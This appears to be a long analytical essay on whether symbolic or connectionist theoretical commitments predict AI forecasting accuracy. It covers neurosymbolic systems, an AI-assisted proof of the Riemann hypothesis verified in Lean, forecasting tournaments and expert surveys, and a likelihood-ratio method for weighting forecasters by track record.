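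Commercial interest would produce that pattern, but company leaders also believe in scaling and can see unreleased models, so the pattern doesn't show how much money affects their forecasts. Individual cases help a little. Commercial interest is the best explanation for the driverless-car dates, since Tesla was selling a "Full Self-Driving" option years before its cars could drive themselves, and Ford's head had no known theory of intelligence to defend. It explains little about Hinton, who worked part-time for Google but had nothing obvious to gain from a shortage of radiologists. It can't explain LeCun, who called language models doomed while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on them.

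Amodei had both theoretical and commercial motives for his forecast. He believed in smooth scaling before Anthropic existed, and he later told Patel, a podcaster, that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That error hardly matters in a forecast about the next decade, but it is longer than the whole period he allowed for reaching 90 per cent. His belief in scaling could have led him to the forecast without any commercial motive. Redwood Research sees more commercial influence in how he described the result than in the forecast itself, since he had an incentive to imply both that the prediction had come true and that AI was progressing quickly.

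## Which school gets credit when a network uses symbolic tools

Many of the strongest results in AI since 2016 have come from neurosymbolic systems, which combine a trained network with hand-written software. When one succeeds, connectionists can credit the network and symbolic researchers can credit the software, so both can count the result as a correct prediction. To judge their claims, we need to know what each part did.

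### What people wrote and what the networks learned

AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. DeepMind trained one network to give each legal move a probability, first on human games and then on games against itself. It trained another to estimate who would win from a given position. Programmers wrote the rules of Go and the procedure for looking ahead. At each position, this search tries the move *a* with the highest value of

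Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here P(a) is the network's probability for move a, Q(a) is the average result so far of the lines explored after it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant. The search tries a move early if the network gives it a high probability, but drops it if the results are poor.

DeepMind measured how much the search contributed in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. Under the Elo formula, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. Some of this strength came from the search, because DeepMind had trained the network to imitate the moves the search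 chose.

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, proves theorems about diagrams. A hand-written engine applies fixed rules to work out everything that follows from the given facts. If the theorem isn't among the results, a language model adds something to the diagram, and the engine tries again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model might add the midpoint of the third side. The engine can then show that the two halves of the triangle match.

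The full system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. Its symbolic engine alone solved 14, or 18 with hand-written rules for what to add to the diagram, while GPT-4 alone solved none. The engine also generated the training examples for the system's own language model.

In AlphaProof, from July 2024, a network suggests steps in Lean, a hand-written search explores them, and Lean rejects any that are invalid. DeepMind trained the network by rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepted. After people translated that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems into formal language, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal.

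A language model that runs code has more control over its tool. The model writes a program, ordinary software runs it and adds the output to the model's text, and the model continues. To multiply two 20-digit numbers, the model only has to copy them correctly into a line of Python, a programming language. People wrote Python, and the model learned when to use it and what to write in it. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 89 per cent on a 2025 school mathematics contest without Python and 98 per cent with it.

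### Marcus's claim and the reply

In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, posted three days after DeepMind announced the olympiad result, Marcus (2024) used the two systems to argue for combining neural networks with symbolic machinery. He also forecast that generative AI, especially ChatGPT, would "soon flame out". He gave no date, but chatbots have since become much more capable and more widely used, so the forecast looks poor.

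Gary Marcus extended the argument to chatbots in July 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. A chatbot that can run Python has access to variables and to operations that apply to any value a variable can hold, which he had long said networks lacked. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored about 25 per cent without tools and 39 per cent with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Its tools included web search and code, so only part of the gain came from running programs.

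Marcus also complained that leading connectionists had tried for decades to hold back the neurosymbolic idea. Scientific American provides some support for this. It quotes LeCun calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, and Sutton saying that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake".

A commenter in the forum discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* replied that Marcus's post "looks like a surrender". The commenter wrote that if letting a model run Python is a win for Marcus's school, the big AI companies have been winning for him since 2022.

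Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument and Marcus's 2001 book were about structure inside a system's own representations, so a network's use of Python doesn't show that it needed symbols inside. To write a correct program, the network must also keep track of variables and nested expressions, which is the kind of ability these critics of connectionism doubted a network could learn from examples.

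I find this reply convincing against the older claims but less so against Marcus's later ones. In 2018 he was already describing deep learning as one tool among many, and he had argued that the search in DeepMind's Go programs was built-in machinery of the kind he wanted. So he didn't invent the broad meaning of "neurosymbolic" after the fact. But the broad meaning makes his prediction safer, since few people denied that a network could be useful as part of a larger program.

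### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026) explains it simply in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each whole number *x* had a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, there would be about 78,630 primes below a million, and there are actually 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the difference between the estimate and the actual count for numbers up to *n* never grows much faster than √*n*, which is 1,000 for a million.

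On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the proof he had found with Claude. He says in a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz that he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and that he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. The dated steps in his timeline run from 6 October to 16 November.

Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof repeatedly applies a construction called a theta lift, and for a weighted count of primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand when *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He also admitted he had little mastery of some of the mathematics involved, so Claude was doing more than filling in details for him.

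Lean was used mainly to check the result. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean accepts a proof only after a small trusted program, the kernel, has checked it. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by reading. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers accepted it. Sutherland used Claude to run some of these checks (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), but the checkers produced the verdicts.

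Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" two days later but thought people had misread it. He argued that it depended heavily on Alpöge, Lean and Mathlib, which holds over two million lines of mathematics that people had built up over years. Most fields have nothing like either tool. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an impressive use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

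Evidence from Anthropic's other projects partly supports him about Alpöge. In August 2026 the company's staff asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, with little more than encouragement. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude failed but made significant progress on a related problem. Anthropic says Claude raised the best known bound for that problem from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. But the November work may have used a better model, so the comparison doesn't show how much Alpöge himself added.

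Many other results also needed no expert guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. According to Anthropic, when Claude wrote a Lean version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August, people supplied only the theorem's one-line statement and occasional comments.

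Marcus is less convincing about Lean, because the August run shows that Claude could find new mathematics without it. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* follows one of Claude's sub-agents, a copy working on part of the problem, for three and a half hours. Another copy had given it an idea to develop. The sub-agent found that the idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a different way that its instructions had not suggested. It did use software, making 53 tool calls, but the Lean version of the August result came afterwards. Alpöge doesn't explain in his statement how much he and Claude relied on Lean while looking for the Riemann proof.

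The comparison with Deep Blue also has a weakness. Deep Blue could only play chess, using a program its builders wrote by hand, whereas Claude learned its mathematics in training and the same family of models also writes ordinary software.

Marcus's evidence of brute force has weakened too. He cited a length of 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. By 25 November there was a Lean version of only 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also checked.

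On the opposing reading, the network deserves most of the credit and the methods should spread. Aaronson says Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove the hypothesis. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

Yudkowsky and Marcus agree more than their tone suggests. Both think that being able to check answers mattered, but they disagree about how much valuable work can be checked the way mathematics can. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, leaves both possibilities open, including that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The proof alone can't settle their disagreement, because mathematics is the field where answers are easiest to check.

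### Four tests for assigning credit

One way to assign credit is to remove the tool and see whether performance collapses. If it does, that supports the people who said the tool was necessary. AlphaGo Zero got much weaker without search, and AlphaGeometry's language model could not prove anything without its symbolic engine. AlphaProof used Lean in 2024, but in July 2025 Google and OpenAI each had a language model solve five of the six olympiad problems in ordinary language, without Lean. Lean was therefore useful in 2024 but not necessary for results at that level.

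Without Lean, the Riemann proof would have been 60,000 pages that nobody could trust. Aaronson noted on the day of the announcement that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be withdrawn, while several without one had. The symbolic school can fairly claim credit for the certainty of the result, even if Lean turns out to have contributed little to the discovery.

**Credit should depend on how the network came to use the tool.** In AlphaGo and AlphaGeometry, programmers fixed how the network and the symbolic part take turns, whereas o3 learned when to run a program. The more a network learns about how to use its tools, the more credit connectionists deserve, since they predicted that training could replace hand-written procedures.

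How much credit a school deserves depends on what it predicted and how it worded the prediction. The prediction that networks will work better with symbolic tools has come true, but it was an easy one to make. The claim that networks need symbols to reach general intelligence is much stronger, and none of these systems confirms it. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. That prediction is more specific than his general case for hybrids, and it fits what has happened so far.

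**Check what the other school ruled out.** A result counts most against a theory that excluded it. LeCun's word "incompatible" has a technical basis, because back-propagation needs smooth functions and a proof checker only accepts or rejects. But reinforcement learning avoids the problem. In its simplest form, it changes each weight *w* by

Δw = η · R · ∂(ln p)/∂w

where p is the probability the network gave to the proof it wrote, R is 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 if not, and η is a small constant. The formula needs the slope of the network's own probability but not of the checker, so a network can learn from Lean's verdicts.

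If AlphaProof counts as neurosymbolic, LeCun's statement was wrong. If "neurosymbolic" covers only symbols built into the network itself, AlphaProof neither refutes LeCun nor vindicates Marcus. A scorer has to use the same definition for both researchers.

| System | Without the symbolic part | Who controls its use | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Far weaker, as measured in AlphaGo Zero | Hand-written search | Shared |
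| AlphaGeometry | No proofs, while the engine alone solves 14 of 30 problems | Hand-written loop | Shared, with more to the symbolic school |
| AlphaProof | Other networks did as well a year later | Hand-written search over learned suggestions | Shared, with more to connectionists |
| o3 with Python | 89 per cent instead of 98 | The network | Mainly connectionist |
| Riemann proof | Discovery unclear, but no practical way to check it | Claude and Alpöge | Connectionist for Claude's mathematics, symbolic for the checking, and Alpöge for the approach |

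These tests change few of the earlier verdicts. Marcus's 2023 claim about multiplication remains a partial hit. He had also suggested that a hybrid might work, and he deserves a separate hit for that because a model with Python multiplies reliably. Kambhampati's claim that language models can't plan by themselves is still a miss, since o1-preview had no planner attached. His proposal that a model make suggestions for a separate program to check was good advice, and AlphaProof works in much the same way.

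o3 had a contest score of 89 per cent before it had access to Python, so not every gain since 2022 came from symbolic tools. If every gain had, Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall would look better. Which school gets credit doesn't affect Marcus's bet with Brundage, because the task of converting proofs tests only whether AI can do it.

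## Whether theoretical commitment predicts forecasting accuracy

Famous forecasts are too biased a sample to show whether a researcher's school affects accuracy. A fairer test would record many forecasters' theoretical views, ask them all the same questions and score the answers later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for politics, and several groups have since done parts of it for AI.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

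In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). Over about twenty years he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question was whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, and the experts divided 100 per cent among the three answers. Someone who knew nothing could put a third on each, which gave Tetlock a baseline.

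Overall, the experts did little better than the baseline. Events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time, and more than a quarter of those they considered certain did not happen.

Tetlock also gave the experts a questionnaire about how they reasoned. He called people *hedgehogs* if they explained most events with one big idea, and *foxes* if they drew on many ideas and doubted all of them a little. The foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, where they knew enough to explain away contrary evidence. Reasoning style predicted accuracy better than education or experience did. But even the foxes were less accurate than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends.

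The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's results underrate expertise on settled matters, because he chose hard questions on which experts disagreed. Defenders of hedgehogs argued that they were often nearly right, or right too early, or willing to accept false alarms in order to catch big changes. Tetlock rescored the forecasts to allow for several of these defences, which narrowed the gap but mostly didn't close it. Later evidence also suggests a smaller effect. In forecasting tournaments funded by US intelligence agencies in the 2010s, Tetlock and his colleagues found that a related trait, active open-mindedness, had a correlation of only about 0.1 with accuracy. It therefore accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in accuracy between forecasters.

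Applying the finding to AI is an inference, because a reasoning style isn't the same as a school. Tetlock also recorded whether experts were on the left or the right, whether they were optimists or pessimists, and whether they thought power or institutions mattered more in world politics. These beliefs are more like the schools, and they barely predicted accuracy. If the same is true in AI, a forecaster's school should matter little, and the habit of explaining everything by that school's main idea should matter more. Minsky would then be a fox, at least by 1991, when he wanted machines with both symbolic and connectionist parts. Hinton reasoned like a hedgehog about radiologists, and so did LeCun about language models, though they erred in opposite directions.

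AI also differs from politics because some of its quantities change smoothly for years. The scaling laws of 2020 rest on one big idea, and they predicted the training results of GPT-3 and GPT-4 well. Foxes have an advantage where no single idea is reliable, as in the politics of the 1980s and 1990s, but they may not have one in forecasting pretraining loss.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

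Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) was the first well-known study of AI predictions as a group. Of the 257 published predictions it covered, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever decade it was made in. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to those of earlier predictions that had already failed.

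The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a misreading of the data. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how people reached their predictions, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". They would therefore have counted an expert who used a model as a non-expert, and might have counted a non-expert who relied on experts' opinions as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

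The clustering of dates doesn't depend on that column, but it is hard to interpret. People who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date than people who expect it in two centuries, so a collection of published dates will contain too many early ones. Most of the 95 dates were also still in the future in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could compare the predictions but not their accuracy. They also didn't sort the predictors by school.

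### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave all its participants the same questions. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it ran from June to October 2022, had 169 participants, and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics.

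By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
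| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four results. The superforecasters' average log score was 2.6 and the experts' was 1.6, where lower is better. However, the four results are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have done badly on all of them.

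This result makes it harder to apply Tetlock's finding directly to AI. Superforecasters earn the title mainly on geopolitical questions, and few of them have a theory of intelligence to defend. If a lack of commitment were enough for accuracy, they should have done at least as well on AI as the experts, many of whom had spent their careers on one approach. Perhaps they did worse because they tend to assume that most things change slowly, a habit that works well in geopolitics.

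Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The experts did better on AI but not overall, and the climate technology questions help explain why. For 2024, the median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than the superforecasters did, and both groups were too optimistic. So part of the experts' advantage on AI may come from a general tendency to expect more from technology, which helped them on AI but not on climate technology.

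Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

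Experts have also done worse than forecasters. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked professional forecasters to predict the best scores on MATH and MMLU a year later. They expected about 13 per cent on MATH, and the best model got 50 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in his contest for 2023, forecasters again expected too little progress and experts expected even less. Experts therefore did better than forecasters in one contest and worse in another, so expertise in AI is a poor guide to accuracy by itself, whichever school the expert belongs to.

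### A prize problem and the current paradigm

The best evidence about the schools comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. Its 339 experts include much-cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Panellists give probabilities every month and explain them in writing. Their explanations sometimes reveal a paradigm commitment, a settled belief about which kind of machinery intelligence needs.

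In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous problems in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. Only one had been solved at the time. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Experts disagreed widely, with the top quarter putting the chance by 2030 at 50 per cent or more and the bottom quarter at 10 per cent or less.

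LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the forecasters' written reasons, which repeat much of the old dispute between the schools. Low forecasters often argued that the current paradigm of language models could not do such work. Several called for "entirely new architectures", and neurosymbolic systems came up more than once. A domain expert wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do creative mathematics at all. Most high forecasters thought that ordinary improvements to language models would be enough, especially with tools such as Lean and some human help.

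A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, along with a version in Lean (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). An internal OpenAI system had proved that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the result caused controversy. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

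The high forecasters were therefore right about the date. They were also right about the means, since both proofs came from language models working with Lean. Lean is a symbolic system, but its use does not support the low forecasters' position, because in 2025 they were contrasting the architectures they wanted with existing language models, which could already use Lean.

LEAP doesn't appear to have resolved the question yet. A "yes" requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution probably needed it. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the institute says only that the problem has "apparently been settled". In its *Millennium Prize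 Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, it calls the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expects a long and difficult path to "rigorous human understanding". If the answer is yes by the first deadline, the end of 2027, the median expert's forecast of 10 per cent will get a poor Brier score of 0.81.

Some forecasters gave low forecasts for reasons other than a belief about architecture. Many low forecasters pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others relied on the Clay institute's rule that at least two years must pass between publication and a prize, although the question requires only a credible report. Some interpreted "substantially assist" strictly. High forecasters often cited the head of DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one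 of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Few low forecasters mentioned this, and some dismissed it as corporate talk. About 20 months after his statement, a rival company solved the problem he apparently had in mind.

Low forecasts also came from people who did not doubt neural networks. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, where most work now uses neural networks. Their median estimate for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd, who thought that scaling would keep working, had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the proof came out, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2035. Gary Marcus did no better, having dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt,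 a former head of Google, whom Todd counts among the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics.

The panel's experts also underestimated AI progress on other measures. In the table below, a model's *time horizon* is the length of the software tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

| Measure | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
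| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics questions | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), programming problems | 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 per cent success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the result is less reliable than it looks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the problems, and earlier models had solved three in total. The time-horizon forecast comes from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and METR published the new figure while panellists were still answering.

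Commitment should also make people slower to change their minds. The panel asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, about nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to farming. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters moved further, as we would expect if they were less committed, but they also started lower and so had more to correct.

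### Sorting the panel, and a dispute about its questions

Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found that the differences were small and rarely significant. They don't report a comparison by school, and profession is a poor proxy for school, since a computer scientist may believe in either approach and an economist may have no view. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between people, so some other characteristic could explain much of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. Language models drafted most of their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, under human direction.

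The panel's best-known question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asks which description will fit best. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. A panellist who expects almost no progress has no suitable option, and the descriptions may lead others to raise their estimates. Murphy replied that the wording "best matching" lets people choose the slow scenario when they expect even less progress, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

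Another objection led the institute to correct its report. The question asks what share of the panel will choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute had presented the answers as probabilities. A panellist who is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose "slow" and one who is 99 per cent sure of it would both answer 30 per cent, so we can't tell from the answer how probable either of them thinks slow progress is. In December 2025 the institute changed the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

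These objections don't affect the Millennium Prize question, which asks directly for a probability. But they are a reason to be careful when comparing schools by their answers to loosely worded questions. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better than people and 2116 for the full automation of labour. People may reasonably distinguish the two, but few would have guessed that the medians would be 69 years apart. If symbolic researchers and connectionists interpret a term such as "general intelligence" differently, they could give very different dates while expecting the same machines.

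### Short and long timelines

A survey of forecasts for 2025 comes closer to sorting people by prior belief. Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts of AI progress that year. The respondents had also said when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
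| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The first column includes OpenAI's o3, which some forecasters did not know about when they answered. The median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but far too low on Cybench, a test of hacking, and on revenue. Some forecasters had expected AI companies to avoid publicising high Cybench scores. The revenue figure that forecasters started from was several months old, but correcting it would not have closed the gap.

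People who expected all-capable machines by 2030 gave higher one-year benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

However, the comparison is between people who expected very fast progress and people who expected fast progress, and it includes few who thought the whole approach was mistaken. Half of the forecasters expected such machines by 2030, and 90 per cent expected them by 2040. AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited the forecasters mainly through its own newsletter and social media.

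You also can't tell a person's school from their timeline. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much we can infer from a high score. Someone could share Erdil's timeline because they believe neural networks lack variables, or because they believe companies adopt new tools slowly.

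### What researchers believe about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey that did ask about architecture. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. About three in five thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic.

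These answers can't be scored because they have no date, and "current approaches" might or might not include the reinforcement learning and tool use behind much of the recent progress. The respondents were also volunteers. But the survey shows that views like Marcus's are common among AI researchers, so a study comparing the schools could find enough participants.

No study found so far has sorted AI forecasters by school in advance and then scored them. LEAP could produce one with little new data collection, because its experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three surveys alone. Researchers could have readers who don't know the outcomes classify each expert from those explanations, then compare the schools' accuracy. If all 339 experts could be placed on a scale from symbolic to connectionist, the study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting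 a correlation of 0.15 between school and accuracy. It would need almost 800 experts to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, like the one between open-mindedness and accuracy.

More people would not solve the other difficulty, which is that the questions tend to be wrong together. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation *ρ*, then *n* questions carry about as much information as

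*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Ten benchmark questions with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth fewer than two. In a period when AI beats most expectations, whichever school expects more will score better on nearly all of them, even if its members would have been just as optimistic in a slow period. Hinton's forecast about radiologists and the dates for driverless cars came from such optimists in the 2010s, and a study that began in 2025 would miss them.

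## How to turn a track record into a weight

Nobody has sorted AI forecasters by school and scored them, so readers have to work out how far to trust each side. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice*, discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's version of this problem, in which a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman thought the experts' past records might be the novice's best evidence, provided the novice can tell which past answers were right. A novice watching two mathematicians solve a hard problem usually can't tell who is right, but Herrmann notes that a reliable computer could solve this by checking the answers. Proof checkers such as Lean now do this for some forecasts about AI and mathematics.

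### The calculation

Suppose that forecasters A and B have both given probabilities for the same events. We start with the prior odds, which express how much more we trusted A than B before seeing any results. For each event, we divide the probability that A gave to what happened by the probability that B gave to it. This is the *likelihood ratio*. Then we multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

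If the posterior odds are *K* to 1, A's weight is *w* = *K*/(*K* + 1), and the combined forecast is

p = w · p_A + (1 − w) · p_B

The natural logarithm of each likelihood ratio is the difference between the two forecasters' log scores on that event, so the method turns log scores into weights.

The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament give us real numbers to work with. With prior odds of 1 to 1, the odds in favour of the domain experts over the superforecasters grow as follows:

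| Outcome | Experts ÷ superforecasters | Ratio | Odds so far | Experts' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% ÷ 9.3% | 2.30 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| MMLU score | 25% ÷ 7.2% | 3.47 | 8.0 to 1 | 89% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% ÷ 20.1% | 2.16 | 17 to 1 | 95% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% ÷ 2.3% | 3.74 | 65 to 1 | 98% |

In an invented example, the experts give some later event a 70 per cent chance and the superforecasters give it 20 per cent. A plain average would be 45 per cent, but with odds of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, the superforecasters hardly affect the combined forecast, which is 69 per cent.

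The formula assumes that one of the two forecasters has the right probabilities, and weights each by how likely they are to be that one. Usually both are somewhat wrong, but there is still a limit on how much worse their weighted average can score than the better forecaster. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market in which every trader bets whatever fraction of their wealth maximizes its long-run growth. The market price is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth, and each result moves wealth between traders exactly as the formula above moves weight. The paper proves that the market's total log score is at most ln(1/*w*) worse than the best trader's, where *w* is that trader's starting share of the wealth.

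With two forecasters and equal starting weights, this limit is 0.69. On the four AI questions, the experts' total log score was 6.21 and the superforecasters' was 10.38. Someone who started with equal weights and updated them after every result would have scored 6.89, while a plain average would have scored 7.76.

### Outcomes that share a cause

Odds of 65 to 1 would be right only if the four outcomes were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved.

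If all four outcomes reflect a single surprise, we should count it once, using the typical ratio. That is the fourth root of 65, which gives odds of about 2.8 to 1. If the outcomes are partly correlated, we can use the effective count from the previous section, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). With a correlation *ρ* of 0.5, four outcomes count as 1.6 independent ones, and the odds are 65^(1.6/4), or about 5.3 to 1.

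| Assumption | Odds for the experts | Experts' weight | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent outcomes | 65 to 1 | 98% | 69% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5.3 to 1 | 84% | 62% |
| One surprise | 2.8 to 1 | 74% | 57% |
| Record ignored | 1 to 1 | 50% | 45% |

The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, and the effective count is only a rough guide here, but the principle behind the count is better established. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

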